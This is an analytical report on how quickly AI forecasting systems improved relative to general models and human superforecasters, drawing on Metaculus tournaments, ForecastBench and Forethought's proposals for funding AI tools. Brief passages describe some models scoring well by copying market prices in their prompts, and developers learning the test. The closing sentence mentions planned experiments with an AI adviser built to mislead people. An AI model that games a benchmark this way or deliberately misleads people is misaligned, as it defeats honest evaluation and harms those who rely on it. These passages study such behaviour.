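| Luck added 3.5 points | 4.5 | 0.9 | 5 months |
| Models improve as they did from o3 to GPT-5.1 | 8 | 0.4 | 20 months |
| Models improve as fast as the bot team did in 2025–26 | 8 | 2.0 | 4 months |

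The last row uses the rate at which the ten best bots improved against the professionals from mid-2025 to early 2026. Some of that improvement came from better harnesses, so 2 points a month is probably too fast for general models alone.

The crowd matters less here than it does for a single peer score. If forecasters A and B answer the same question among N entrants, the difference between their scores is

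score of A − score of B = 100 × N/(N − 1) × ln(p_A ÷ p_B)

where p is the probability that each gave to what actually happened. The other entrants' forecasts cancel out. With the 134 bots of fall 2025, N/(N − 1) is 1.008, so a gap of 8 points means nearly the same thing in a strong field as in a weak one, as long as the questions are similar.

General models could take longer to gain the next 8 points than they took to gain the last 8, which would make a harness's lead longer than nine months. Raising the probability of the true outcome from 50 to 60 per cent gains 18 points, while raising it from 90 to 99 gains fewer than 10. As forecasts improve, fewer points remain to be gained, and much of what remains may depend on things nobody can know in advance. Nobody has measured enough generations of models on comparable questions to say how much longer the lead would be.

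### Which parts of a harness earn the points

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked a system sold by the start-up FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7 per cent, with reasons and 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A rival start-up's system, Preseen, gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent.

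Searching in several rounds has the best evidence. In fall 2025, Metaculus entered a version of its plain bot modified to direct its own searches, which finished 10th, while the best ordinary baseline finished 14th. The winner in mid-2025, a hobbyist's bot called Panshul42, searched in six or seven steps and wrote separate reports on how often similar events had happened before and on what was special about each case. Paying for a better search service seems to make little difference. Metaculus compared several services over three seasons and found no consistent winner, although fall 2025 bots that used more sources tended to score higher (r = 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

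Combining several forecasts also helps, but the baselines already combine five, so this can explain only part of the gap. The spring 2026 results give some idea of how much combining different bots adds. Against the professionals, the top bot alone scored −4.5 points per question, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The gain of 2.5 points is worth nearly three months. It disappears if the team gets too large, because the bots added later are worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer 2026.

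Recalibration, the kind of final correction that the AIA Forecaster makes, is the cheapest of the three. Makers fit a curve to a bot's past forecasts:

new odds = c × (old odds)^a

Suppose we estimate from past results that a is 1.5 and c is 1. A forecast of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. When Metaculus applied a correction of this kind to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. But newer bots may not need this correction. In the spring 2026 survey of bot makers, those who used code to push probabilities towards the extremes scored somewhat worse than those who didn't (r = −0.30).

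Some harnesses help mainly by preventing very large losses on single questions. If a bot gives 1 per cent to an event that happens, and a rival gives it 50, the bot loses 391 points to the rival on that question. Averaged over 297 questions, that is 1.3 points per question, equal to about six weeks of general progress. Makers therefore keep their bots' forecasts within limits, such as 3 and 97 per cent. Among fall 2025 prize winners, bots with such limits did clearly better (r = 0.48).

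That result did not replicate in the next tournament. In the spring 2026 survey, Metaculus found no relationship between limits and scores (r = −0.03), and none for careful use of historical base rates, which had also looked helpful in the fall. None of the 33 features it tested had a statistically significant relationship with performance after allowing for the number of tests. So there is good evidence that the best harnesses beat plain bots, but much less evidence about which parts of a harness improve performance.

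According to Metaculus, none of the open models that developers have trained specially for forecasting has yet beaten the best general models of its time. Mantic, another start-up, trained an open model on past questions until it was about as good as Gemini 3 Pro, then a leading general model from Google. Using the trained model may save money, and combining its forecasts with those of other models can improve the result because its errors differ from theirs.

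### Forty hours or four months

The makers of the top ten bots in fall 2025 reported working on them for anywhere from under 40 hours to more than four months full-time. Among all survey respondents, hours worked had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08). Metaculus had found something similar in mid-2025, when the three best outside makers were students or hobbyists who had each spent no more than 80 hours on their bots. Three companies finished just behind them.

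A naive calculation makes this work look very productive. Sixty hours is 0.03 of a working year, so if those hours produced a nine-month lead, the gain would be 300 months per researcher-year, about 5,000 times the rate in the example of ten researchers and $10 million. A maker who spent four months full-time for the same lead would still gain 27 months per researcher-year.

One person's hours do not account for the whole lead. Most of the gain seems to come from the first week or two, when a maker connects a good model to a few sources and fixes the obvious faults. The correlation between hours and score is a better guide to the effect of further hours. Suppose the standard deviation of bots' average scores is 6 points, which is only a guess. With a correlation of 0.08, a maker whose hours are one standard deviation above the average would score about half a point more, a gain of 16 days.

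The correlation is also uncertain. With 39 people surveyed, a measured value of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.24 to 0.39. The correlation was 0.20 in the mid-2025 survey and 0.32 in the spring 2026 survey. Using 0.32 would raise the gain in this example from 16 days to two months, but that figure could be due to chance, since it was for one of 33 features that Metaculus tested.

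Effort could matter more than these correlations suggest. Only prize winners had to fill in the survey, so most makers of poor bots are missing from it. In fall 2025, the respondents who won nothing had spent very little time, while everyone who reported more than 80 hours won money. A survey that included every abandoned or broken bot would probably show a stronger relationship.

The hours spent on a bot also don't reflect what its maker already knew. The maker of TomL2bot, which came eighth in mid-2025, spent 41 to 80 hours on it, but he had previously worked at Metaculus and written the original prompts for its plain bots. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, his bot averaged 9.5 points and the plain bot averaged 4.6. The difference is worth five and a half months, although the margins of error overlap. A newcomer could not count on getting the same result in the same number of hours.

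Newcomers do benefit from other people's work, however. Metaculus gives away a template bot that takes less than an hour to set up, and several successful bot makers have published their code. A hobbyist who starts from these and finishes in the top ten after 30 hours relies on hundreds of hours of other people's work, and would have achieved much less in that time without it.

Some effort goes into the wrong things. Metaculus used an automated method to improve the prompt for GPT-4.1, judging each version by how close its forecasts came to those of the Metaculus community. The new prompt scored better on that test, but in the live fall 2025 tournament it averaged 2.8 points, against 4.7 for the old one. An afternoon reading a bot's worst forecasts can easily be worth more than a month of work on a sophisticated method. One bot maker traced an 80-point loss to a mistake over units on a single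 question.

Running a good bot costs little compared with salaries. In fall 2025, the 15 highest-placed prize winners spent about $1.40 per question and the lower half of the winners about $0.50, or $420 and $150 for a tournament of 300 questions. Winners also called a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the others. The relationship was again weaker in spring (r = 0.17 for cost), so spending more doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

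If a funder pays for another hundred hours of work on a bot that already searches well and avoids gross errors, the work will probably add days to the bot's lead over general models. The first hundred hours spent on a kind of question that nobody has built for, such as whether a company's own project will finish on time, might add months. Metaculus found no published test of AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions with access to its private documents.

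### How long the lead has lasted

Specialised forecasters at first had hardly any lead over general models. In the four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, Metaculus's best plain bot came 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd. After the third tournament, Wilson and Bash of Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered most and that further prompting and infrastructure brought only marginal gains.

Most entrants had avoided o1, the best model at the time, because of its price, and the same happened with o3 in the next tournament. Metaculus was therefore comparing plain bots on the best models with elaborate bots on weaker ones. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 makers surveyed were using a leading model, and the best ordinary baseline dropped to 14th. grace_mclain's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (2026) concludes that choices about the harness matter much more once everyone uses leading models.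 In early 2025, then, a funder could probably have improved many bots more cheaply by paying for o1 than by hiring engineers.

In spring 2026 the best baseline slipped again, to 18th. But the number of bots had risen from 134 to 173, and the baseline finished in the top 10.4 per cent both times, so its lower rank does not show that the lead was growing. Metaculus had also left its own bots unchanged, and its best one ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten best-placed outside makers who answered the survey had moved to the newer GPT-5.4 by the end of the season.

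Bots soon fall behind if their makers never update them. The plain bot running GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024, 17th of 44 in the fourth, 44th of 45 in the first quarter of 2025, and then 82nd of 96.

The bots' results against the professionals show how quickly the whole field improved. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast, does the same for the professionals, and scores each question as

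100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

using the probabilities given to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well. The last column shows what each average would mean on a question where the professionals gave the true outcome 80 per cent.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bot team's forecast if professionals gave 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71 per cent |
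| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73 per cent |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67 per cent |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65 per cent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79 per cent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80 per cent |

The apparent decline in early 2025 may have happened mostly because Metaculus had just added numerical and multiple-choice questions, which were hard for the bots, and because the professionals were getting used to working as a team, rather than because the bots got worse. Wilson reports that by summer 2026 the two teams' results were not significantly different, and only four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

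The bot team gained almost 19 points in the little over nine months between mid-2025 and early 2026. General models, improving at 0.9 points a month, would account for about 8 of these, leaving 10 for better harnesses, different questions and chance. That fits fairly well with a harness gain of 5 to 11 points, and three of the ten bots on the 2025 team were plain baselines, whereas none were in 2026. But the two averages are so uncertain that the remainder could be between about 1 and 20 points.

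The most recent estimate of the lead is at the low end of Metaculus's range. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander judged that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were "only about six months behind" specialised forecasters, and expected them to match the best humans by the end of the year. He had recently talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute but gave no calculation. The lead may have shrunk since fall 2025, or it may have been six months all along.

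Metaculus's own projection suggests the opposite. In May 2026, Metaculus extended the trend in plain bots' scores and estimated that they would overtake the professionals around June 2027. The harnessed team had matched the professionals in early 2026, so the plain bots lag the team by about 15 months. This comparison is unfair to the plain bots because it sets a single bot against a team of ten, and a team gains 2 or 3 points just from combining its members' forecasts. Adjusting for that reduces the lag to about a year.

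Occasionally specialised bots have almost no lead over general models. In a forecasting contest with 2,975 entrants, most of them human, the best bot was GreeneiBot2, which later won the spring 2026 tournament. According to *Open Thread 419* on Alexander's blog, it came ninth, and a plain Metaculus bot running o1 came eleventh. One contest proves little, but it illustrates that the lead of six or nine months is an average over many questions, so someone who asks only a few may notice no difference.

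The evidence fits the view that specialised bots have kept a lead over general models for about a year so far because their makers keep moving their harnesses to new models. A better test would be to keep one harness unchanged, run it on every new model, and see whether it adds the same number of points each time. In 2025 Wilson and Bash said they hoped to test harnesses directly by entering bots that would stay the same throughout a tournament.

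### Whose lead it is

Alexander attributes the specialised forecasters mostly to start-ups, and names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. Preseen entered two of the top five bots in the spring 2026 tournament and Mantic entered another, but hobbyists made seven of the top ten, including two of the top three. Preseen also came third in that season's Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with the general public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) found that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup as of August. However, he works with Preseen and warns that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

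Both groups would probably have built forecasters without a grant. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Claims like this are hard to check, and the luckiest traders are the most likely to make them, but even a small chance of such profits attracts investors. Many hobbyists would presumably have taken part for the challenge and a share of the prize money.

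The nine-month lead over plain models was therefore achieved by a large group, and no funder can credit it to a single member. One team may add little. GreeneiBot2 won the spring tournament with an average of 18.9 points per question, and the next best average in the top ten was 18.3. Without GreeneiBot2, the best available bot would have been 0.6 points worse, a loss of about three weeks at the usual rate of improvement. Even that may overstate its contribution, since the difference is far smaller than the margin of error.

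The group's work was cheap for what it achieved. In spring 2026, 133 people or teams owned bots in the tournament. If they spent an average of 80 hours each, the total was about five researcher-years, or $2.7 million at the earlier example's rate of $500,000 a year. A nine-month lead would then have cost $0.3 million per month gained. The true cost is higher if the start-ups' engineers worked on their systems full-time for years, as some may have done.

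A funder may have more influence by helping all entrants than by backing one. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes, a free template and regular advice on what worked. Without the tournaments, makers would have taken longer to learn to use leading models and search in several rounds, and companies would have found it harder to prove that their systems were good. If the tournaments gave everyone good harnesses even one month sooner, they were a bargain. But no similar field has gone without such tournaments, so there is no comparison from which to estimate how much time they saved.

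## Did AI forecasters match superforecasters sooner because people pushed?

A lead over general models, like the one in the Metaculus tournaments, does not prove that specialised work helped AI match superforecasters sooner. ForecastBench allows a more direct check, because the institute that runs it published the date on which it expected AI to match superforecasters, and several systems matched them some months after that projection was published. Comparing the projected and actual dates suggests that specialised work brought parity forward by zero to five months. A more exact estimate is difficult because the projection could easily have been wrong by a year, and the actual date depends on which test one accepts.

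### How the benchmark works

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public data series, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

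The benchmark has two leaderboards. The baseline board is for general models that answer a standard prompt without tools or market forecasts. The tournament board allows harnesses, extra training, web searches and teams of models, and entrants also get a recent market price for each market question. New entries appear on the boards after 50 days, because the institute needs about that long to score them reliably.

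The human standard dates from July 2024, when *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gave 39 superforecasters nine days to work on 200 questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model did worse, at 0.122, about the same as a survey of the general public.

### What the institute expected, and what happened

The institute made its October 2025 projections by extending the trend in the best models' scores, and revised them slightly in January 2026. The table shows the October intervals.

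| Questions | October projection (95 per cent interval) | January projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | October 2026 | Several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026 |
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | May 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | April 2026 | One system ranked above superforecasters on 29 June 2026 |

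AI was therefore on time for dataset questions, two or three months late for market questions, and apparently three or four months early overall.

Some of these differences come from how the boards work. A system from the company Cassi AI, entered as Cassi-2026-05-10, overtook the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). If the name contains the submission date, this happened 50 days after submission, so the system was probably good enough by 10 May and the board's waiting period explains most of the delay.

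An evaluator could also say that AI forecasters matched superforecasters on dataset questions in March. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters that month on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters.

The intervals are too wide to rule out a large effect. Parity would have had to come before December 2025, eleven months ahead of the central projection, to fall outside the overall interval, so an effort that brought it forward by ten months would still have looked consistent with the trend. The interval for market questions began seven months before the institute published it.

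Other forecasts would give very different answers. In a podcast that the institute cites, Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Someone who took Silver's guess as the counterfactual would conclude that AI forecasters arrived at least nine years early.

Karger and colleagues also projected AI forecasting accuracy from computing power instead of dates. This makes an appealing counterfactual because laboratories decide how much computing to use mostly for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Across the models tested, a tenfold increase in training computing improved the Brier score by about 0.028. The projection matched the superforecasters' score at 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but the top of the 95 per cent interval was about 900 times the bottom. If the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, that range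 would span more than four years.

### Indistinguishable is not the same as equal

In July the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. It could not rule out equal accuracy for Cassi's system (p = 0.41), two from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) or one from Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

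A system can pass this test while it is still clearly behind on the trend line. Suppose the standard error of the gap is 0.010 Brier points, about the same as the standard error of the superforecasters' score in the 2024 exercise. The usual one-sided test then cannot detect a gap smaller than about 0.016. The institute estimates that systems also improve by 0.016 a year, so a system would become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters about a year before its trend line crossed their score. On a benchmark with fewer questions, the standard error would be larger and a system would pass even sooner.

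On the same assumption, Cassi's p-value implies that it is about 0.002 behind, or less than two months of progress. The xAI and DeepMind systems would be about 0.010 behind, or seven to eight months. At that rate, Cassi would have matched the superforecasters in September 2026, a month or two before the institute's projections. One or two months seems a fairer estimate of how early parity came than the gap between July and November, although the real standard error may be quite different.

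### Why arriving on schedule proves little

Even if parity had come exactly when the institute expected, deliberate effort could have brought it forward, because the trend includes the effects of past effort. Suppose a quarter of the yearly gain of 0.016 comes from people who work specifically on forecasting. With their work, models close the October gap of 0.020 in 15 months. Without it, they gain 0.012 a year and need 20 months. The effort brings parity forward by five months, even though parity arrives on the date the trend predicted.

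It is hard to say how much past effort the October trend reflects. It probably reflects little work on harnesses, because the institute had run the models itself, with basic prompts and no access to news, and opened the tournament board to outside entries only that month. But it does reflect any work the laboratories had done to make their general models better at weighing evidence and estimating probabilities. If a laboratory trained a model on forecasting questions in 2024, for example, that would have made the trend steeper.

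General progress may also have slowed after October while specialised teams made up the difference. The overall date could then have stayed the same, even though it would have been several months later without the teams' work.

### Comparing the two boards

In principle, the baseline board measures general progress, and the tournament board also captures the effect of specialised work. In October 2025, the best models were improving on market questions by 0.036 Brier points a year on the baseline board and 0.015 on the tournament board. The tournament rate was lower because several models were copying the market prices in their prompts, not because tools slowed them down. Copying good prices gave these models good scores from the start, which left little room to improve. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

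The price matters far more than most improvements in the models. Dominus compares runs in which the institute gave general models the same questions with and without it. The scores are on the Brier Index, which ForecastBench has used since March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Higher scores are better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The difference is about 0.13 Brier points, or nearly four years of progress at the baseline board's rate. Subtracting one board's scores from the other's would therefore mostly measure how much being told the price helps the models.

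Dataset questions have no market price to copy. The October projection, based on general models with basic prompts, was that AI would match superforecasters on these questions in June 2026. The best systems of any kind did so in May, but a one-month gain is much too small to distinguish from error.

Across all questions, the projection from those same simply prompted models was that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, close to Alexander's estimate of the end of the year for general models. If specialised systems matched superforecasters between July and September, they were two to five months ahead of general models. That lead is shorter than the nine months Metaculus estimates a good harness is worth. One possible reason is that nobody outside the institute could enter before October 2025, so the leaderboard doesn't include the best harnesses from summer 2025.

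This comparison may soon be harder to make. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline board, the only part of the benchmark that tracks what general models can do without help. Paying to keep the board might be worthwhile for a funder who wants to know how much time specialised work gains.

### Who built the leading systems

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then forecast, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The company had made only incremental changes since January. Another developer, Torchcast, had the top three entries on the July preliminary leaderboard, using a mix of its own and commercial models. Seventeen entries on that leaderboard ranked above the superforecasters.

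With so many entrants, no single company can have moved the date very far. When the institute reported that Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, it noted that an anonymous entry had done so too. That was on 16 July, 17 days after Cassi's crossing. Without Cassi, an evaluator reading the board would have recorded the same milestone at most 17 days later. (This assumes that the anonymous entry was not Cassi's own.)

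xAI and Google DeepMind did not need a grant to enter, and the start-ups may not have needed one either, so philanthropic money probably had more influence on the tests than on the systems.

### Who paid for the tests

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $1.24 million for three tests of AI forecasting through one call for proposals. The Forecasting Research Institute received $100,000 for its work with Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory (*Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). The start-up FutureSearch received $606,600 for a benchmark on geopolitical events (*FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting*), and Metaculus received $532,400 to compare AI and human forecasters (*Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments*).

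The institute has received much more than this for all its work. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) lists $10.08 million over three years, which also pays for research on existential risks and early warning signs. Karger and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant that will keep ForecastBench running until at least mid-2027.

One attempt to fund the tools themselves came too late to affect the 2026 result. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving offered $8–10 million for AI forecasting and reasoning projects, with applications closing in February 2026 and a first reply promised within six to eight weeks. By then Cassi was close to submitting its winning entry. Coefficient Giving also decided in February to wind down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

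### What the benchmark may have sped up

A public leaderboard gives developers a target and a way to impress customers. For example, Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that runs on a single graphics chip, and mentions that the company has entered it in ForecastBench. The institute that runs ForecastBench also publishes the questions, the outcomes and thousands of forecasts with their reasoning, partly so that others can use them to train models. A team without its own data could save months by training on this material.

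The benchmark would be good value even if it sped up the field only slightly. In the earlier example of ten extra researchers, each day gained cost about $270,000. At that price, the $100,000 grant would be worth the money if it brought AI forecasters forward by nine hours. If a tenth of the general support also went to the benchmark, it would need to bring them forward by about four days.

Nobody has measured whether ForecastBench helped AI forecasters match superforecasters sooner. Without it, developers would still have had other tests, including the Metaculus tournaments and the benchmark that FutureSearch was building. ForecastBench added a comparison with superforecasters, which gave companies a claim that newspapers and customers could understand. That may have attracted entrants.

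Coefficient Giving worried that its grants might speed up AI in general by producing training data or encouraging developers to chase benchmark scores. It judged the risk acceptable, mainly because the grants were modest and would pay for applications rather than more powerful models.

Some of the improvement could also come from developers learning the test, but most of it is probably real. Good Judgment points out that developers now know where the dataset questions come from and how the templates work, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time in 2024. That knowledge should help much less in the Metaculus tournaments, which use other questions, yet the bots there also nearly closed their gap with professionals between mid-2025 and early 2026.

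### The trouble with a 2024 baseline

Besides objecting to the age of the human score, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, says the forecasters behind it worked in a rush and largely alone, and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, while ForecastBench averaged eight and sometimes had only three. But about halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues let the forecasters read one another's forecasts and discuss the questions, so they were not quite as isolated as Good Judgment suggests.

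A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set one model against the median of a group. That complaint was reasonable for GPT-4.5 but applies less to Cassi, which combines several models.

A fixed human standard helps in judging whether AI reached a certain level early, because an arrival date means little if the standard keeps changing. Whether AI can beat the best human teams of 2026 is a separate question. The result was also similar in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament that Wilson describes, where the human standard was current.

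A more serious weakness is that the AI systems and the superforecasters never answered the same questions. The institute compares them indirectly, through other models and estimates of question difficulty, and says this method becomes less reliable over time. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, but together they counted as much as the 521 dataset results.

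Readers can also mistake a change of scale for progress. The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. Dominus traces the drop to harder questions entering the pool, which lowered the whole scale. A plot of the published figures would show the superforecasters' scores falling, and readers might conclude that AI had caught up faster than it had.

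### Forecasting or copying the price?

Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems get good market scores by following prices. Dominus tested this by calculating what a system would score if it only copied the market price in its prompt. This score can be calculated because ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by the market's own error. In August 2026 this "copier line" was 70.93 on the Brier Index, and three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored at or below it.

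The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the line and Cassi 5.7 points above it, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36 per cent seemed about right. But the evidence that either beats the market is not very strong. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better only when Dominus tested them individually, which is defensible because others had singled them out beforehand.

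Luck may also have affected when the crossing happened. In April the best AI system was about 0.002 Brier points worse than the market, and by August Cassi was 0.022 better. At the October rate for market questions, an improvement that took four months would have taken about 19. Incremental changes to Cassi's software don't seem enough to explain so fast a gain. The size of Cassi's edge over the market is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.006 to 0.040.

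Copying market prices matters to a funder because a ministry can already look those prices up. It needs help with questions that have no market, and parity on ForecastBench's market questions doesn't show when AI will match superforecasters on those, or on conditional questions such as how a new law would affect crime. Alexander reports that the institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still put it behind superforecasters in November 2026. Funding may be able to bring parity forward by more on these than on ordinary yes-or-no questions, where AI has already caught up or nearly so.

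The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but it had published no results by early December. If the new group does better than the old one, perhaps with help from AI tools, the official date of parity could move to 2027 or later even if the AI systems stay the same. An evaluator would then need to use both the 2024 standard and the new one, because the institute's October and January projections were for the 2024 standard.

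## Forethought's case for speeding up these tools, and how early work gets overtaken

Companies were already competing to match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so extra funding probably made little difference to the date. A funder might gain more time on tools that companies neglect, as Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* in March 2025. They found it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important AI tool forward by decades. They thought the gain might be only a few months or weeks for a tool that is fashionable or has obvious commercial value. They thought many months or even years might be possible for a tool that few customers will pay for, that is hard to picture, or that is held up by something other than AI.

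These ranges are judgements rather than calculations. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reason that money and talent keep flowing into AI because there are more good opportunities than people to take them, so an extra team can usually find something to speed up. But the field's growth also reduces how far that team can bring work forward. In the earlier example, ten extra researchers brought it forward by only 13 days, instead of 37, when the field doubled every year.

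In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi gives vaccines as an example of how long a product can lag behind its technology. Scientists had proved the mRNA method by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines that used it did not arrive until late 2020. A funder could not have removed most of that gap, though, because COVID-19 did not appear until the end of 2019. Elicit, which had few rivals at first, is a better example.

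### What Forethought wants people to do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest four ways to speed up a tool. A funder can pay for specialised data, or for tests that developers will compete to pass. Engineers can build harnesses. People with influence over an AI company or a government can persuade it to use computing power on the tool. If the AI is already good enough, the most useful work may be a better interface, stronger privacy protection or a brand that people trust. They mostly leave out better learning algorithms, because those improve AI at nearly everything.

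They proposed that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) should focus on such tools straight away, and more than half once the tools become a big deal. The proposal covers tools for negotiation and AI safety research as well as for forecasting and reasoning. Vaintrob, discussing the article on Forethought's podcast, called the 30 per cent figure loose and guessed that it meant roughly five times the number of people then doing this work.

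Others would move fewer people. Qureshi suggests a few hundred for now, because nobody yet knows which projects will be useful. A commenter on Forethought's article preferred 5 per cent, and expected companies to build most forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, because politicians and business leaders would love to have them. The reply was that a tool can be worth speeding up even if it would be built eventually. That is true, but how many people should work on a tool depends on how much sooner their work would deliver it.

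### How an advance shrinks

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several "futility dynamics" that could reduce an advance or remove it altogether.

Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a bank wants better inflation forecasts, a start-up is probably already selling them, so a grant for another inflation forecaster will achieve little. Forethought responds by choosing tools that the market rewards poorly. Vaintrob adds that the market is slower than it looks, because models often have a capability for months before anyone builds a usable product with it.

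Investors may also gradually pull out when a funder steps in, a form of crowding out. Forethought replies that this may take a year or two. The longer it takes, the more the field gains from the funding. Suppose a foundation pays for five extra engineers for two years, or ten engineer-years, and investors respond by steadily withdrawing five of their own. If they take two years, the field still gains five engineer-years. If they take one year, it gains two and a half. The field could lose some of that gain later if investors are just as slow to return when the grant ends.

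Automation can also overtake early work. A program that takes a team a year to write in 2026 might take an AI system a weekend in 2028, so the early version would save less effort than it seemed to. Vaintrob compares this to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way, and suggests that it may be better to help build the next excavator. For people who want to start now, Forethought recommends work that automation will speed up least, such as collecting human judgements or running biological experiments.

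Finally, a new model can make the work irrelevant, either because the tool no longer works with it or because nobody needs the tool any more. Deep learning did this to earlier generations of translation software. Forethought suggests aiming for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict, or working on things that will outlast a particular model, such as good datasets.

Vaintrob thinks a gain that lasts only until the next model can still be worth having if people face serious problems in the meantime. Vaintrob cites 2023 research that found that improvements made after a model's main training, including harnesses, could help as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing power in training. If the largest training runs grow fivefold every year, that is a lead of one to two years. Metaculus's estimate of nine months for forecasting harnesses is probably a better guide for these tools,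 because it comes from newer models and live questions.

### Do early gains compound?

Forethought also hopes that some gains will compound, because a better forecaster might help researchers to build the next one. A simple calculation suggests that this effect is small unless the tool speeds up research enormously. Suppose a tool arrives d months early, and research towards its successor goes faster by a fraction g once people have the tool. Then

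advance of the successor = d × g ÷ (1 + g)

In this model, the time gained shrinks with each generation of tools. If the first tool arrives three months early and speeds up research by 10 per cent, its successor arrives only about eight days early. If the first tool doubles the speed of research, its successor arrives six weeks early.

An early tool could do more than this if it attracted investors or led a laboratory to take up the work. Ought tried to convince the laboratories, but this had no clear effect on their products.

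### Finnveden's two tests

In August 2024 Lukas Finnveden, also of Forethought, suggested two ways to tell whether work on these tools would last. Good projects should benefit from more computing power and address problems that industry isn't already motivated to solve.

The first test is what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods that use more computing power tend to eventually outperform methods that depend on human knowledge. An engineer who tells a forecasting bot to look up historical frequencies first and recent news second is relying on human knowledge. Finnveden expects future forecasters to move back and forth between such considerations without a fixed list of steps.

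Having AI systems write forecasting questions and check the answers later passes this test, because more computing power means more questions to train on. Finnveden imagines a future in which one system writes questions about what tomorrow's newspaper will report, others make forecasts, and another reads the paper the next day and scores the forecasts.

Better general-purpose agents pass the first test but fail the second, because every large AI company already wants them. The table applies both tests to four kinds of work. The answers about industry are partly judgements about the situation in 2026.

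| Work | Gains from more computing power? | Is industry already motivated? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps for a forecasting harness | Little | Yes |
| Better general-purpose agents | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic writing and scoring of questions | Yes | Increasingly |
| Experiments on which arguments lead people to the truth | Partly | Little |

A project that passes the second test when a funder approves it may fail it before the team finishes. In 2024, for example, Finnveden recommended generating forecasting data, and by 2026 the start-up Mantic had trained a model on past questions for commercial use.

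Some projects also have deadlines. A capable model trained on nothing from the last few years would help researchers test methods for long-range forecasting, because they could ask it about events whose outcomes they already know. One way to get such models is to train on data in date order and save copies along the way. The developer has to decide to do this before a big training run starts, and would first want small trials to show that it doesn't make the model worse. A funder who pays for those trials a month too late might have to wait for the next training run.

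Experiments on people are urgent for a different reason. Researchers may be able to test an AI system on old questions later, but people already know what happened over the last three years. To find out whether people forecast better or worse after talking to an AI adviser, researchers have to ask them about the future and wait. Finnveden wants some of these experiments to include an adviser that tries to mislead people, to see whether they notice.

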